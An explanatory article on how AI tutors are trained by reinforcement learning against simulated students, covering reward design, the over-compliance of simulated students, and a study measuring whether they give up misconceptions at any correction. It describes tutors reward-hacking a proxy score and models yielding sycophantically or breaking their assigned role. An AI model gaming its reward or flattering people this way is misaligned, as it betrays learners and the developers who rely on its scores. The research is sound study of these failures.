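# Over-Compliant Simulated Students as a Reward for Training AI Tutors

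## How a simulated student comes to score a tutor

An AI tutor is a large language model that teaches through conversation by asking questions, giving hints and responding to a learner's attempts at a problem. Developers increasingly train these tutors by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that scored well. Real learners are too slow and expensive for this, so a second language model, the simulated student, usually takes their place. Simulated students tend to agree with the tutor, claim to understand and abandon their mistakes more readily than a real learner in the same state would. This over-compliance matters because the student's behaviour affects the tutor's score.

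### From chat assistant to tutor

The tutor and the simulated student usually both start out as ordinary chat assistants. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. At that stage it only continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with five more questions. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on requests paired with good responses until it treats a message as something to act on.

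Preference training usually follows. People, or a model that imitates their judgements, compare several responses to the same request, and training moves the assistant towards the responses they rated higher. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the assistant to earn high ratings from it. This produces helpful assistants but, by default, rather poor tutors. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) point out in *The Assistance Dilemma* that ratings of single responses favour immediate help. A model that holds back an answer, or asks a question whose value shows only several turns later, is rated lower as a result.

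Reinforcement learning can also train a model directly for teaching. It adjusts a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. The tutor policy is the tutor model, which chooses the next message to send. The model produces messages without being shown the right ones, something scores the outcome, and training makes the messages that led to high scores more probable.

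Nobody can compute whether a person now understands fractions, so developers have to use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the learning they want. Raising the proxy without achieving what it stands for is called reward hacking, and a model can do it without intending to. If a shortcut raises the score more easily than teaching does, training reinforces the shortcut.

### One training episode

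*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop from ETH Zurich in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Much of the recent work builds on this loop or criticizes it.

Each conversation starts with a maths problem that has a single numerical answer. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the researchers kept only problems that it solves unaided between 1% and 60% of the time, so that there is something left to teach. Either the student or the tutor speaks first, chosen at random. The student opens with an attempt, which may be right, wrong or partly right, while the tutor opens by asking for one. They then alternate until the tutor ends the conversation or it reaches 16 turns.

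After the dialogue, the student model attempts the problem several times with the whole conversation as input, and a program calculates the share of correct answers, called the solve rate. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript, and the tutor loses points if the judge finds that the tutor gave away the solution or tutored unhelpfully. The solve rate and any penalties are combined into one score for the dialogue.

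That number means little alone because some problems are easier than others. The ETH group therefore used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The tutor holds eight dialogues about the same problem, which differ because both models choose their words partly at random. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each dialogue's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. It then makes the tutor more likely to produce the messages it wrote in dialogues with positive results, and less likely to produce those from dialogues with negative results. For example, if six dialogues score 0.5 and two score 0.9, the average is 0.6, so the 0.9s become about +1.7 and the 0.5s about −0.6. The update changes only the tutor's weights and skips the student's words.

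All the tutor's messages in a dialogue share its number, so a pointless remark in a successful conversation is reinforced as much as the hint that made it succeed. Dividing by the spread also means that the size of a difference hardly matters. If seven dialogues score 0.50 and one scores 0.52, the higher one gets about +2.6, which is more than the clear successes in the previous example got. A small quirk in how the student reacts can therefore influence the training if nothing else separates the dialogues.

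### Where the score comes from

A tutor's score can come from what the student says during the conversation, a judge model's assessment of the transcript, the student's later answer to the same problem, or its answer to a new one. Real systems often combine these sources.

Scoring what the student says provides feedback at every turn. In *UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate model writes several correct replies that a student could give at that point in the dialogue. The tutor's score rises with the probability that the student model assigns to the most likely of these replies, and with the similarity in meaning between the student's actual reply and the closest of them. (A further term rewards help at a suitable level of difficulty.) Wei, Zhang and colleagues designed this measure partly because a student's correct answer may only repeat what the tutor has just said. But the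 measure may not avoid this problem. The student model's probabilities are based partly on the tutor's latest message, so a message that contains the correct reply should make that reply more probable.

A predictor can replace the speaking student. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses a model that estimates, from the dialogue so far and the skills involved, whether the student's next reply will be correct. Given a random correct reply and a random incorrect one, the model ranks the correct one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither of these methods rewards the tutor for assent, a student's bare statement that it agrees or understands. No published system seems to do so outright, though assent can still influence a score indirectly.

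A judge model can score the tutor. In *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge grades complete transcripts on eight dimensions, including accuracy, withholding the answer, Socratic guidance, adaptation to the student and emotional support. The method compares dialogues within a group on each dimension separately and then averages the results, so that no single dimension dominates. A judge can assess the teaching itself, including things no test would measure. But it also takes the student's evolving understanding into account, and if it infers that understanding from the student's words, then a student saying it understands counts as evidence in the tutor's favour.

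Testing the student on the tutored problem looks more reliable, because a program can check the answer. The ETH loop does this, as does *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which takes the student's accuracy with the tutoring conversation in view and subtracts its accuracy without it. The subtraction does not change what the tutor is trained to do. The student is frozen, so the tutor cannot affect its unaided accuracy on a given problem, and, as Xu and colleagues note, maximising the improvement is the same as maximising success after tutoring. The test cannot distinguish a student that worked the answer out from one that found it in the transcript. *Sherpa* partly addresses this by blocking any tutor message that reveals the final answer.

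The remaining option is to test the student on a new problem. Macina, Kapur and Sachan tutor the student on one problem and test it on a variant with different numbers or a different story but the same solution structure. They also hide the tutor's words during the test, so the student sees only what it wrote. The score is the student's gain divided by the largest gain possible. For example, a student that goes from 25% to 40% correct has gained 15 of the 75 available points, for a score of 0.2. Of the four options, this is the most like an ordinary exam, although a language model is taking it.

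### The student as part of the reward

Reinforcement learning usually separates an environment, which responds to actions, from a reward, which grades the result afterwards. The simulated student replies to the tutor, so under this division it belongs to the environment, along with the problem set and the turn limit.

In the ETH loop, the model that plays the student both replies to the tutor and takes the test, and its test answers determine most of the score. Its weights never change, so it doesn't learn in the usual sense. Macina and colleagues say explicitly that the student's state of knowledge is whatever the dialogue so far enables the model to do. A "learning gain" here means that a fixed model answers better with certain text in its context than without it.

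Two simulated students may start with the same wrong answer. One drops it when the tutor asks "are you sure?", while the other keeps it until it meets a contradiction it cannot explain away. The same tutor message therefore earns a high score from the first student and nothing from the second. Swapping the students would change which messages training reinforces, just as rewriting the reward formula would. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies, calls the simulated learner "part of the method, not a neutral instrument". *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the simulated student that trains its chess tutor a reward model.

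A tutor is meant to help real students, and the simulated student, here Llama, only stands in for them. Wherever it reacts differently from a real student, the score is off. The opponent in Go training also affects the score, but it isn't considered part of the reward because beating opponents is the program's purpose.

So it matters how people make these students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes the general recipe: a language model predicts the student's next turn from the conversation so far, the problem and a prompt. If the prompt does all the work, the result is a role-playing simulator. If developers also train the model on records of real people, it is a fine-tuned simulator. (Macina and colleagues take neither route. They give their student no persona at all, so that its errors are its own.)

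A typical role-playing prompt is short. The one in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tells the model that it is a student learning maths, that it believes its answer is correct, and that it should respond naturally. The user's message then contains the problem, the wrong answer and the teacher's feedback. Instruction tuning and preference training taught the model to satisfy the user's message, but a convincing student might have to resist the teacher's correction in it.

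### Why not use real students?

Researchers train AI tutors with simulated students mostly because training takes many conversations, and simulated students answer at machine speed for the price of the computing. The ETH training set holds 10,000 problems, so one pass through it at eight dialogues per problem would take 80,000 conversations. Yang and colleagues, who needed records of individual learners, found that the median learner in a large collection of English essays had written three, and they estimated that collecting data on that scale takes months to years.

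GRPO also requires the student to begin eight conversations from the same state of ignorance, so that it can compare them. A frozen model can do this as often as needed, but a real learner who has worked through a problem once can't come to it fresh again.

Simulated students also spare real ones from the early lessons, when a half-trained policy may confuse people or tell them false things. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) describes them as a low-risk way to try out teaching strategies before using them in a classroom. This seems right, provided that someone eventually checks the strategies on people. Such checks are still rare. Only 10 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues surveyed measured learning in people directly.

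### Simulated learners before language models

Using a model of the student to decide how to teach is a much older idea than chatbots. Richard Smallwood's 1962 doctoral dissertation treated computerised teaching as a decision problem, in which the machine uses a model of the student to choose what to present next. A decade later, the psychologist Richard Atkinson modelled the learning of German vocabulary with three states for each word: unlearned, temporarily learned and permanently learned. His program picked the word most likely to become permanently learned at the next step. *ADVISOR* (Beck, Woolf and Beal, 2000) came closer to today's arrangement. One part of the system learned to predict how pupils would perform, and another used reinforcement learning on those predictions to learn a teaching policy.

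Other researchers built simulated learners for different purposes. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) says that teachers practised on them, students learned by teaching them, and designers hoped to test new lessons on them quickly and cheaply. Many ran on hand-written rules. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how these rule-based models represented errors as systematic bugs in a procedure, such as always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. The models were easy to inspect but laborious to build, and they handled open-ended subjects badly. The field was also weak at checking simulated learners against real ones. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues cite a review of work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half the studies offered no formal validation.

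Simple students of this sort are still in use. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) trained a policy that decides which topic to teach next, using a single equation as the student. The chance of a good response rises linearly with the number of exchanges on a topic, but stays at zero until the student has mastered the topics that come before it. They chose the equation because repeatedly running a language model through conversations of up to a hundred turns would have taken too much computation.

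A simulated student that doesn't read what the tutor writes can't be talked into anything, but it also scores good and bad explanations the same. Training a tutor to converse requires a student that responds to words, and a language model can play that role. But it can also be swayed by things like a confident tone or a leading question, which adds a new source of error to the score. This raises the question of what a tutor learns when its student gives in too easily.

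## Agreement, correct answers and conceptual change

When a tutor corrects a mistake, the student may say "I see", give the right answer, or come to think differently about the problem. A reward usually measures only some of these. They are easy to treat as a single event because, in a good lesson, they happen at about the same time.

A small subtraction is enough to pull the parts apart. A pupil works out 82 − 25 and gets 63, by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column: 5 − 2 = 3 and 8 − 2 = 6. The right answer is 57. The pupil should have borrowed, turning 82 into seven tens and twelve ones, so that 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 − 2 = 5. (*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* uses the same mistake to illustrate how students respond to feedback.)

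### The rule behind the wrong answer

A misconception is a systematic wrong idea that produces predictable errors, and the answer 63 looks like the result of one. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), which drew on several thousand pupils' subtraction tests, distinguishes bugs from slips. A bug is a precisely defined faulty version of the correct procedure, usually only slightly different from it, while a slip is an unintended mistake. Brown and VanLehn counted a faulty procedure as a bug only if it could generate the answers to an entire test, so a teacher who finds a pupil's bug can predict the exact digits of the next wrong answer. The pupil who got 63 will probably answer 71 − 38 with 47 instead of the correct 33.

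The same pupil should get 68 − 25 right. No column needs borrowing, so the faulty rule gives 43, just as the correct one does. A tutor therefore couldn't use that problem to tell whether the pupil had stopped using the faulty rule.

Brown and VanLehn attribute such errors to pupils getting stuck on an incomplete procedure and improvising. A pupil who has never learned to borrow gets stuck at 2 − 5 and reverses the digits to continue. This doesn't explain every wrong answer. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) notes that the computer programs built to diagnose subtraction errors failed with about half of the children they analysed. Some pupils who write 63 have presumably slipped, or switch between rules from day to day. This will matter for judging how quickly a student should give in.

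### Four replies to a correction

Suppose the tutor has responded to the 63. The pupil might reply, "Oh, I see! That makes sense now, thanks." This expresses agreement, which may or may not reflect what the pupil believes. The reply contains no arithmetic, and the pupil may well write 63 again.

Or the tutor works through the whole sum, gets 57, and the pupil says, "So it's 57." The pupil copied this, but it is still a correct answer, which means the right answer to the current problem, however the student got it.

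In another version the tutor says only that 63 is wrong, and the pupil replies, "Oh, I should have borrowed. 12 − 5 is 7 and 7 − 2 is 5, so it's 57." The tutor hadn't mentioned borrowing, so the pupil must have known about it already. A real pupil who replies like this had probably made a careless mistake. A simulated student that does so is re-solving, meaning it drops the error it was supposed to have and works out the answer from the model's own knowledge.

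Finally, the tutor sets 71 − 38 and the pupil says, "33. I can't take 8 from 1, so I split up one of the tens. 11 − 8 is 3, and 6 − 3 is 3. Before, I was doing 8 − 1, but that's a different sum." The old rule would have failed on this problem, and the pupil can explain why. This is good evidence of conceptual change, the replacement or reorganisation of a misconception, which should show on new problems and after a delay. It would be better evidence if the pupil could still do it next week. (A frozen language model has no next week, so a delayed test has no obvious counterpart for a simulated student.)

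The re-solved reply causes the most trouble because it reads like learning. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* sorts replies into six categories, and it counts a student who moves to 57 with a plausible explanation as a "correct flip", whether the tutor's feedback supplied the explanation or the model could have given it from the start. Most of the failures in that study took this form, and bare capitulation was rare. Reading the reply more closely wouldn't help much, because the two cases differ in what the tutor had said beforehand and in whether an unhelpful remark would have produced the same 57.

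### Each can happen without the others

Agreement without understanding is easy to find in recordings of real lessons. Graesser, Person and Magliano (1995), in *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring*, give an example from a middle school where older pupils were tutoring seventh graders in algebra. The tutor asks whether the pupil has trouble with a certain kind of word problem, and the pupil twice says no. The tutor then asks the pupil to write an equation for a problem in which Dan earned 56 dollars, twice as much as Jim. The pupil replies, "Uh, I can't write the equations."

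A pupil can also give a right answer without understanding it, as in "57, I guess, but I don't get why." Chi (1996), in *Constructing Self-Explanations and Scaffolded Explanations in Tutoring*, suggests that some ordinary tutoring moves may encourage this, because a tutor who poses a question, gives feedback and asks whether the student has understood may teach an ideal template for solving such problems without producing deep understanding.

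A pupil's idea can change even when their answer is wrong and they say they are confused. For example, a pupil might borrow properly for the first time but take 12 − 5 to be 8, answer 58 and complain of being completely confused. The old rule has gone, which may be the most important change in the lesson. A reward based on the final answer would give the tutor no credit for it, and a judge who trusts what pupils say about themselves might mark the tutor down.

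Students can also agree and give right answers without changing their underlying ideas. In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, Posner, Strike and colleagues interviewed university physics students who had finished a unit on Einstein's special relativity, along with some of their instructors. They found that people could apply the theory's postulates and formulas without revising their notions of space and time. One tutor on the course, who could presumably have passed its exam, accepted that moving rods get shorter, but only because he thought the shortening was a matter of perception and the rod itself stayed the same.

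### What it takes to change an idea

Posner and colleagues (1982) sought to explain why misconceptions so often survive teaching that contradicts them. They borrowed from the philosophy of science, comparing a student who gives up a central idea to a scientist who gives up a theory. They proposed four conditions for such a change, which apply fairly well to subtraction.

The student must be dissatisfied with the existing idea. Our pupil might check the answer by adding, and find that 63 + 25 makes 88, not 82. The new idea must also be intelligible, so the pupil must be able to picture 82 as seven tens and twelve ones. It must seem plausible from the start, perhaps because it agrees with what happens when the pupil pays with coins and gets change. And it should look fruitful, as a way to solve problems that the old idea couldn't handle, such as 300 − 47.

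Contradictory evidence alone often doesn't make students dissatisfied with their existing idea. According to Posner and colleagues, students have to understand why the result conflicts with their idea, believe that they need to reconcile the two, care about being consistent, and find that their attempts to fit the result into the old idea don't work. One student in the interviews, who believed that time runs at the same rate everywhere, said that results implying otherwise "don't really mean all that much". When students do change their ideas, the change is usually gradual, with false starts and frequent reversals.

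They say that learning is not simply the acquisition of correct responses, and they call it non-rational to accept a theory because the book or the instructor says it is true. On this account, a pupil who switches to 57 out of deference hasn't undergone conceptual change, even though the tutor is right.

The theory of conceptual change seems usable for borrowing, provided the expected change is much smaller than the upheavals Posner and colleagues had in mind, like the move from Newton to Einstein. The faulty rule fits naturally with a belief that each column is its own sum, and borrowing makes no sense to a student who believes that. Applying the theory may still seem heavy-handed, because learning to borrow could also be described as correcting a procedure.

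Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied how people respond to evidence that contradicts their beliefs. From cases in the history of science, psychology and classrooms, they proposed seven possible responses. Here is how each might look in a pupil who has just seen that 63 + 25 = 88.

| Response | What the subtraction pupil might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | Go on to the next sum |
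| Reject it | Decide that the addition must be wrong |
| Exclude it | Say that adding has nothing to do with taking away |
| Hold it in abeyance | Find it odd and assume that someone will explain it later |
| Reinterpret it | Say that 88 is bigger because adding makes things bigger |
| Make a peripheral change | Keep the rule but allow an exception for sums like this one |
| Change the theory | Give up the rule and look for another |

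Only the last of these changes the core idea. The real students in Chinn and Brewer's collection are at least as stubborn as the invented ones in the table. In one classroom, a teacher placed a current meter on each side of a light bulb to show that the bulb doesn't use up the current, and many pupils decided the equipment was broken. In a university chemistry laboratory, 45% of the students whose correct results contradicted their expectations said the results were wrong.

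A pupil can respond in several of these ways and still say "yes, I see". A pupil who has reinterpreted the evidence or added an exception believes that it now makes sense.

Later work supports the list but complicates the lesson teachers drew from it. Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, broadly confirmed the seven responses and added an eighth. An analysis by the education researcher Potvin, summarised by Research Outreach, found that the various responses, including theory change, occurred at comparable frequencies. It also found that presenting a contradiction works poorly in isolation and much better with activities that help students process the new knowledge.

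Real students do sometimes change their ideas quickly. Chinn and Brewer cite two studies of how people think about the water a sunken object displaces. In one, 3 of the 12 people who thought that weight determines the amount switched to volume after seeing evidence against their view. In the other, a lesson using such evidence convinced more than 70% of adolescents in a single session. How fast a realistic student gives up an idea therefore depends heavily on the idea and the teaching.

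### Whether "yes, I understand" means anything

Real students also agree when they don't understand, which makes a simulated student's false assent harder to condemn. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, studied 27 undergraduates on a research methods course. Three graduate students tutored each topic the instructor considered troublesome, and every undergraduate attended two sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Ten of the 54 recordings had audio problems, leaving 44 to transcribe and analyse.

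Questions such as "Do you understand?" made up 35% of the tutors' questions. The students said "yes" 57% of the time and "no" 7% of the time, and otherwise gave no answer. Person and colleagues compared these replies with how well the students did on the course. The share of "yes" answers had almost no correlation with exam scores (0.07) or final grades (0.05). The share of "no" answers correlated at 0.42 with exam scores, so stronger students more often said they didn't understand. The correlation of "no" answers with final grades was weaker, at 0.20, and not statistically significant.

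Students' answers to the tutors' questions were a better guide to their performance. The share of answers that were wrong, vague or missing correlated at −0.52 with exam scores and −0.49 with final grades.

These numbers are limited evidence. With about 27 students, a correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.3 to 0.4. The exams also covered the whole course, and only 10% of the questions dealt with material from the tutoring sessions. The study therefore shows that students who say yes a lot aren't noticeably better students, but it doesn't test whether any particular yes was true.

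The evidence for a more complex pattern is even weaker. Students with B and C grades said yes most often (62% and 61%), while A students (46%) and those with C-minus or D (52%) said it less often. Person and colleagues called this pattern only marginally significant and asked for further research. A year later, Graesser and colleagues described it as significant, without the caveat.

Person and colleagues offer two explanations for why students so often say they understand. Students may be polite, since saying "I don't understand" can sound like a complaint about the tutor's explanation. Or they may sincerely think they understand, because people are bad at noticing gaps in their own knowledge. The difference matters for a simulation because a polite student knows that something is missing and might reveal it under gentle questioning, whereas a student who is sincerely mistaken will find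 out only by trying a problem.

Human tutors mostly don't set that problem. Graesser and colleagues analysed the same university sessions and 22 algebra sessions from the middle school. They found that after working through an answer, tutors checked understanding 92% of the time just by asking students whether they understood. Tutors asked an easy follow-up question 7% of the time, and very rarely anything more demanding. Records of real tutoring therefore contain a good deal of agreement that nobody tested, and a simulator that imitates those records faithfully will produce it too.

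### Over-compliance is an excess

A simulated student that says "I see" without understanding may therefore be perfectly realistic. The fault lies in doing it more readily than a real learner in the same state would. For a given state and a given tutor message, over-compliance is a difference between two probabilities:

over-compliance = P(simulated student complies) − P(real learner complies)

A positive value means the simulated student is too easy to lead, and a negative value means it is too stubborn. Either error distorts a tutor's score. "Complies" can mean agreeing, claiming understanding or following directions, but it must refer to one behaviour at a time, because a simulated student could claim understanding at a realistic rate and still drop its mistakes far too easily.

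If the 57% of yes answers is used as the human rate, a simulated undergraduate that said yes 95% of the time would be over-compliant by 38 percentage points by this measure. But those undergraduates were sitting across from a graduate student whose feelings they might hurt. People typing to an AI tutor may be less polite. If so, the human rate would be lower and the excess larger.

The definition depends heavily on the words "in the same state". The state includes what the learner knows, which misconception they hold and how firmly, and what has already happened in the conversation. Imagine that half the pupils who write 63 have slipped and the other half have the bug. When the tutor asks, "Are you sure?", 90% of those who slipped correct themselves, but only 10% of those with the bug do, so the overall rate is 50%. A simulated student that corrected itself half the time in every case would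 match this average exactly, but it would be over-compliant by 40 percentage points when it was meant to have the bug and too stubborn by 40 points when it was meant to have slipped.

This makes the comparison with real pupils laborious. Researchers would have to give pupils enough problems to establish who has the bug, give those pupils the same feedback that the simulated student receives, and count how many change their answers. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* has no human baseline. It measures whether simulated students respond more to feedback that addresses their misconception than to feedback that doesn't. A simulated student that responds equally to both is clearly not behaving like someone with a stable bug, but how much more compliant it is than a real pupil can only be inferred. Simulated students are much easier to test, because an experimenter can specify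 the wrong answer in the prompt and try one correction after another.

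## Giving up a misconception at any correction

A correction that explains a pupil's misconception should work better than one that explains a mistake the pupil didn't make. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, May 2026) tested whether this holds for simulated students and found that it mostly doesn't. Five of the seven language models tested switched to the right answer more than 90% of the time whatever the teacher said, even if it was only that the answer was wrong.

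### Three corrections for one mistake

Each trial starts with a maths problem, a wrong answer and a label for the misconception that produces that answer. The model, playing the student, receives the problem and the wrong answer but not the label. A teacher then responds in one of three ways.

Targeted feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer. For a student who thinks 82 − 25 is 63, it might explain why you can't swap the digits in a column when the lower one is larger. Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception from the same area of maths, perhaps by reminding the student to line up the columns. Generic feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" In all three cases, the teacher finishes by asking what the student now thinks the answer is.

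GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote both the targeted and the misaligned feedback. Its instructions for the two differed only in the description of the misconception, and each required it to keep to three sentences and not reveal the answer. The two kinds of feedback should therefore be about equally detailed and encouraging, and differ mainly in whether the diagnosis fits.

Do and colleagues built about 1,000 trials from each of two datasets. Malrule pairs problems with the wrong answers that known faulty procedures produce. Eedi contains real multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are labeled with misconceptions, so the misaligned feedback there could address the misconception behind another wrong option to the same question.

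A flip is a move from the wrong answer to the right one, and a move to some other wrong answer doesn't count. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the flip rates under targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, then the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A student scores 1 if it always gives up its misconception after targeted feedback and never does otherwise. A student that gives it up every time scores 0, but so does one that never gives it up, so distinguishing them requires the rates as well as the score.

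On Malrule, Llama-3.1-8B flipped 73% of the time after targeted feedback, 68% after misaligned feedback and 59% after generic feedback. Its score is 0.73 − ½(0.68 + 0.59) = 0.095. For GPT-OSS-120B the rates were 96%, 94% and 93%, so its score is 0.96 − ½(0.94 + 0.93) = 0.025. The published scores for all seven models, which can differ slightly from these because of rounding, are as follows.

| Model | F_T (Malrule) | F_M (Malrule) | F_G (Malrule) | SFS (Malrule) | SFS (Eedi) |
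|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Even the small positive scores can overstate how well a model distinguishes a right diagnosis from a wrong one. SFS can be rewritten as (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G). The first part measures whether the right diagnosis works better than the wrong one, and the second whether detailed feedback works better than "try again". For Llama-3.1-8B the two parts are 0.05 and 0.045. For Llama-3.3-70B they are 0.02 and 0.08, so most of its score comes from responding to detail, whether or not the detail fits. A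 model could score 0.4 without distinguishing right from wrong diagnoses if it flipped 90% of the time after either kind of detailed feedback and 10% of the time after generic feedback. F_T − F_M seems more useful for judging a tutor's diagnosis, and it never exceeded 0.07 for any model on either dataset.

### Better solvers discriminate less

Do and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between a model's capability and its SFS. They measure capability by F_G, reasoning that a model that gets the right answer after "try again" could have solved the problem without help. But F_G is also subtracted in the formula for SFS, so some of the correlation is built in. A cleaner measure of capability would have been how many of the problems each model solves when it isn't playing a student.

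Size doesn't explain much either. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the seven models, scores as low as models twenty or thirty times larger, and the two Llama models score about the same as each other even though one has 8 billion parameters and the other has 70 billion. The correlation comes mostly from the difference between the two Llama models and the other five. It still makes sense, because a model can only re-solve problems it knows how to solve, and Qwen3-4B is evidently good enough at school maths to do so.

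A second version of the prompt told the models to consider whether the feedback connected to how they had approached the problem. This raised both Llama models' scores to 0.14 on Malrule, but only because they flipped less often at generic feedback. The gap between targeted and misaligned feedback barely changed, and the other five models' scores did not change.

A third version was meant to make the model commit to its wrong answer by having it explain the answer in one sentence before the teacher responded. GPT-4o-mini rated these explanations for coherence and for how well they fit the hidden misconception. Several of the stronger models scored well, which means they had worked out the misconception from the wrong answer alone, but they still dropped it when the teacher corrected them. The weaker models sometimes did worse than in the single-turn version. Qwen3-4B, whose explanations scored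 below 50% on average, more often became confused or moved to a new wrong answer.

### How the students replied

To see what the flips looked like, Do and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B sort the replies into six categories. The model first checked whether the student ended on the right answer, then whether the student ended on a new wrong answer or kept the old one, in that order. Here are the categories, with replies the subtraction pupil might give.

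| Category | Final answer | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flip | 57 | "I forgot to borrow. 12 − 5 is 7 and 7 − 2 is 5, so 57." |
| Sycophantic flip | 57 | "Oh, you're right, 57." |
| Different wrong | 53, say | "If I borrow, I think I get 53." |
| Constructive pushback | 63 | "But why can't I take the 2 from the 5?" |
| Passive maintain | 63 | "Thanks, but I still get 63." |
| Confusion | None | "Now I don't know what to do with the tens." |

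Under this scheme, a faithful student gives a correct flip after targeted feedback. After the other two kinds of feedback, it pushes back, keeps its answer or is confused. The stronger models overwhelmingly gave correct flips after all three kinds. Sycophantic flips, where the student changes its answer without engaging with the feedback, were rare.

In one trial the problem was to solve |x + 1| = −14, and the student's answer was 13. An absolute value can't be negative, so there is no solution. The targeted feedback pointed this out. The misaligned feedback said that the bars apply to the whole expression, so you can't take |x| and then deal with the 1 separately. Although the misaligned feedback hadn't mentioned that absolute values can't be negative, Qwen3-80B-Thinking replied that it had totally forgotten this and concluded that there was no solution.

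The rarity of sycophantic flips depends somewhat on how the judge distinguished them from correct flips. Its instructions were to count a reply as a correct flip if the student engaged with the feedback or explained the correction. Chat models explain nearly everything, so a model that was in effect just giving in could be counted as making a correct flip because it included an explanation. The flip rates are more reliable, because the judge only had to compare the final answer with the right one.

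### Is this sycophancy?

Do and colleagues call the failure sycophantic problem solving, and the name has some merit. "Try again" gives the student no help with borrowing. It tells the model only that the teacher thinks the answer is wrong, and this is enough for the model to abandon its assigned role. If sycophancy includes pleasing one's conversation partner at the expense of such a role, the behaviour qualifies. It would also count under SycEval, a 2025 test in which a challenger disputes a model's answers to maths and medical questions. According to *FIGS* (2026), SycEval counts any change in correctness as sycophancy and calls a change from wrong to right "progressive". *FIGS* objects that this lumps together giving in to pressure and accepting a valid correction.

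"Sycophantic" doesn't describe the absolute-value reply well, though. A sycophantic student would accept the teacher's diagnosis that the bars were the problem, and probably get the sum wrong again. Qwen3-80B-Thinking instead ignored the diagnosis and found the real mistake.

Models also show too much knowledge when they get no feedback from a teacher. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared real fifth-grade readers with models told to act like them. The children averaged 68.7% correct, GPT-5.4 97.4% and Gemini-3.7-Flash 98.5%. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* calls this a competence paradox, in which a broadly capable model has to behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes the difficulty as one of suppression, since role-play requires the model to hold back knowledge it has.

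This behaviour doesn't clearly fit the categories used in research on sycophancy in ordinary assistants. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user pushes back without new information, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. A simulated student that changes its answer from 63 to 57 when told "try again" corrects a wrong answer without seeing any evidence. The 63 also was never the model's own answer, because the prompt assigned it.

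Re-solving therefore seems the better name for what the model does, though a tendency to please the teacher could still be what triggers it. The experiment can't settle this because every trial includes a correction. A control in which the teacher merely asks for the answer again would help. If the model changed its answer just as often, pleasing the teacher would have little to do with it. It would also help to test problems the model can't solve, because a sycophantic student should still give up its old answer and guess, while a re-solving student would have no right answer to switch to.

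*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) provides some evidence close to the first control. It collects cases in which a simulated pupil, talking with a human teacher, showed more knowledge than its prompt allowed. One pupil was supposed to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Asked how many of 325 apples would remain after the teacher took 30, it should have said 315, but it correctly said 295. The question was not a correction. When Xu and colleagues gave the same model the triggering questions from the subtraction lessons again, without the earlier conversation, it broke its role 61.7% of the time. With the conversation included, the rate was between 70% and 90%, depending on how they supplied it. These questions had already caused failures, so the rates don't measure how common such failures are. They do suggest that re-solving needs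 no correction, and that something in a conversation makes it more likely.

The difference hardly matters for a tutor in training. If the student flips at any correction, a careful diagnosis earns the tutor little more reward than "try again". The difference matters more for anyone who wants to fix the student, because making a model less agreeable doesn't remove its ability to subtract. General resistance to suggestion also has a drawback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed a more credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, including when it should have changed its answer. A simulated student like that might keep its misconception through good teaching as well as bad.

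### What would a real class score?

A perfect SFS of 1 would be strange for real pupils. Some have only slipped and should flip at "try again", while others have the misconception and will keep it even after a good explanation.

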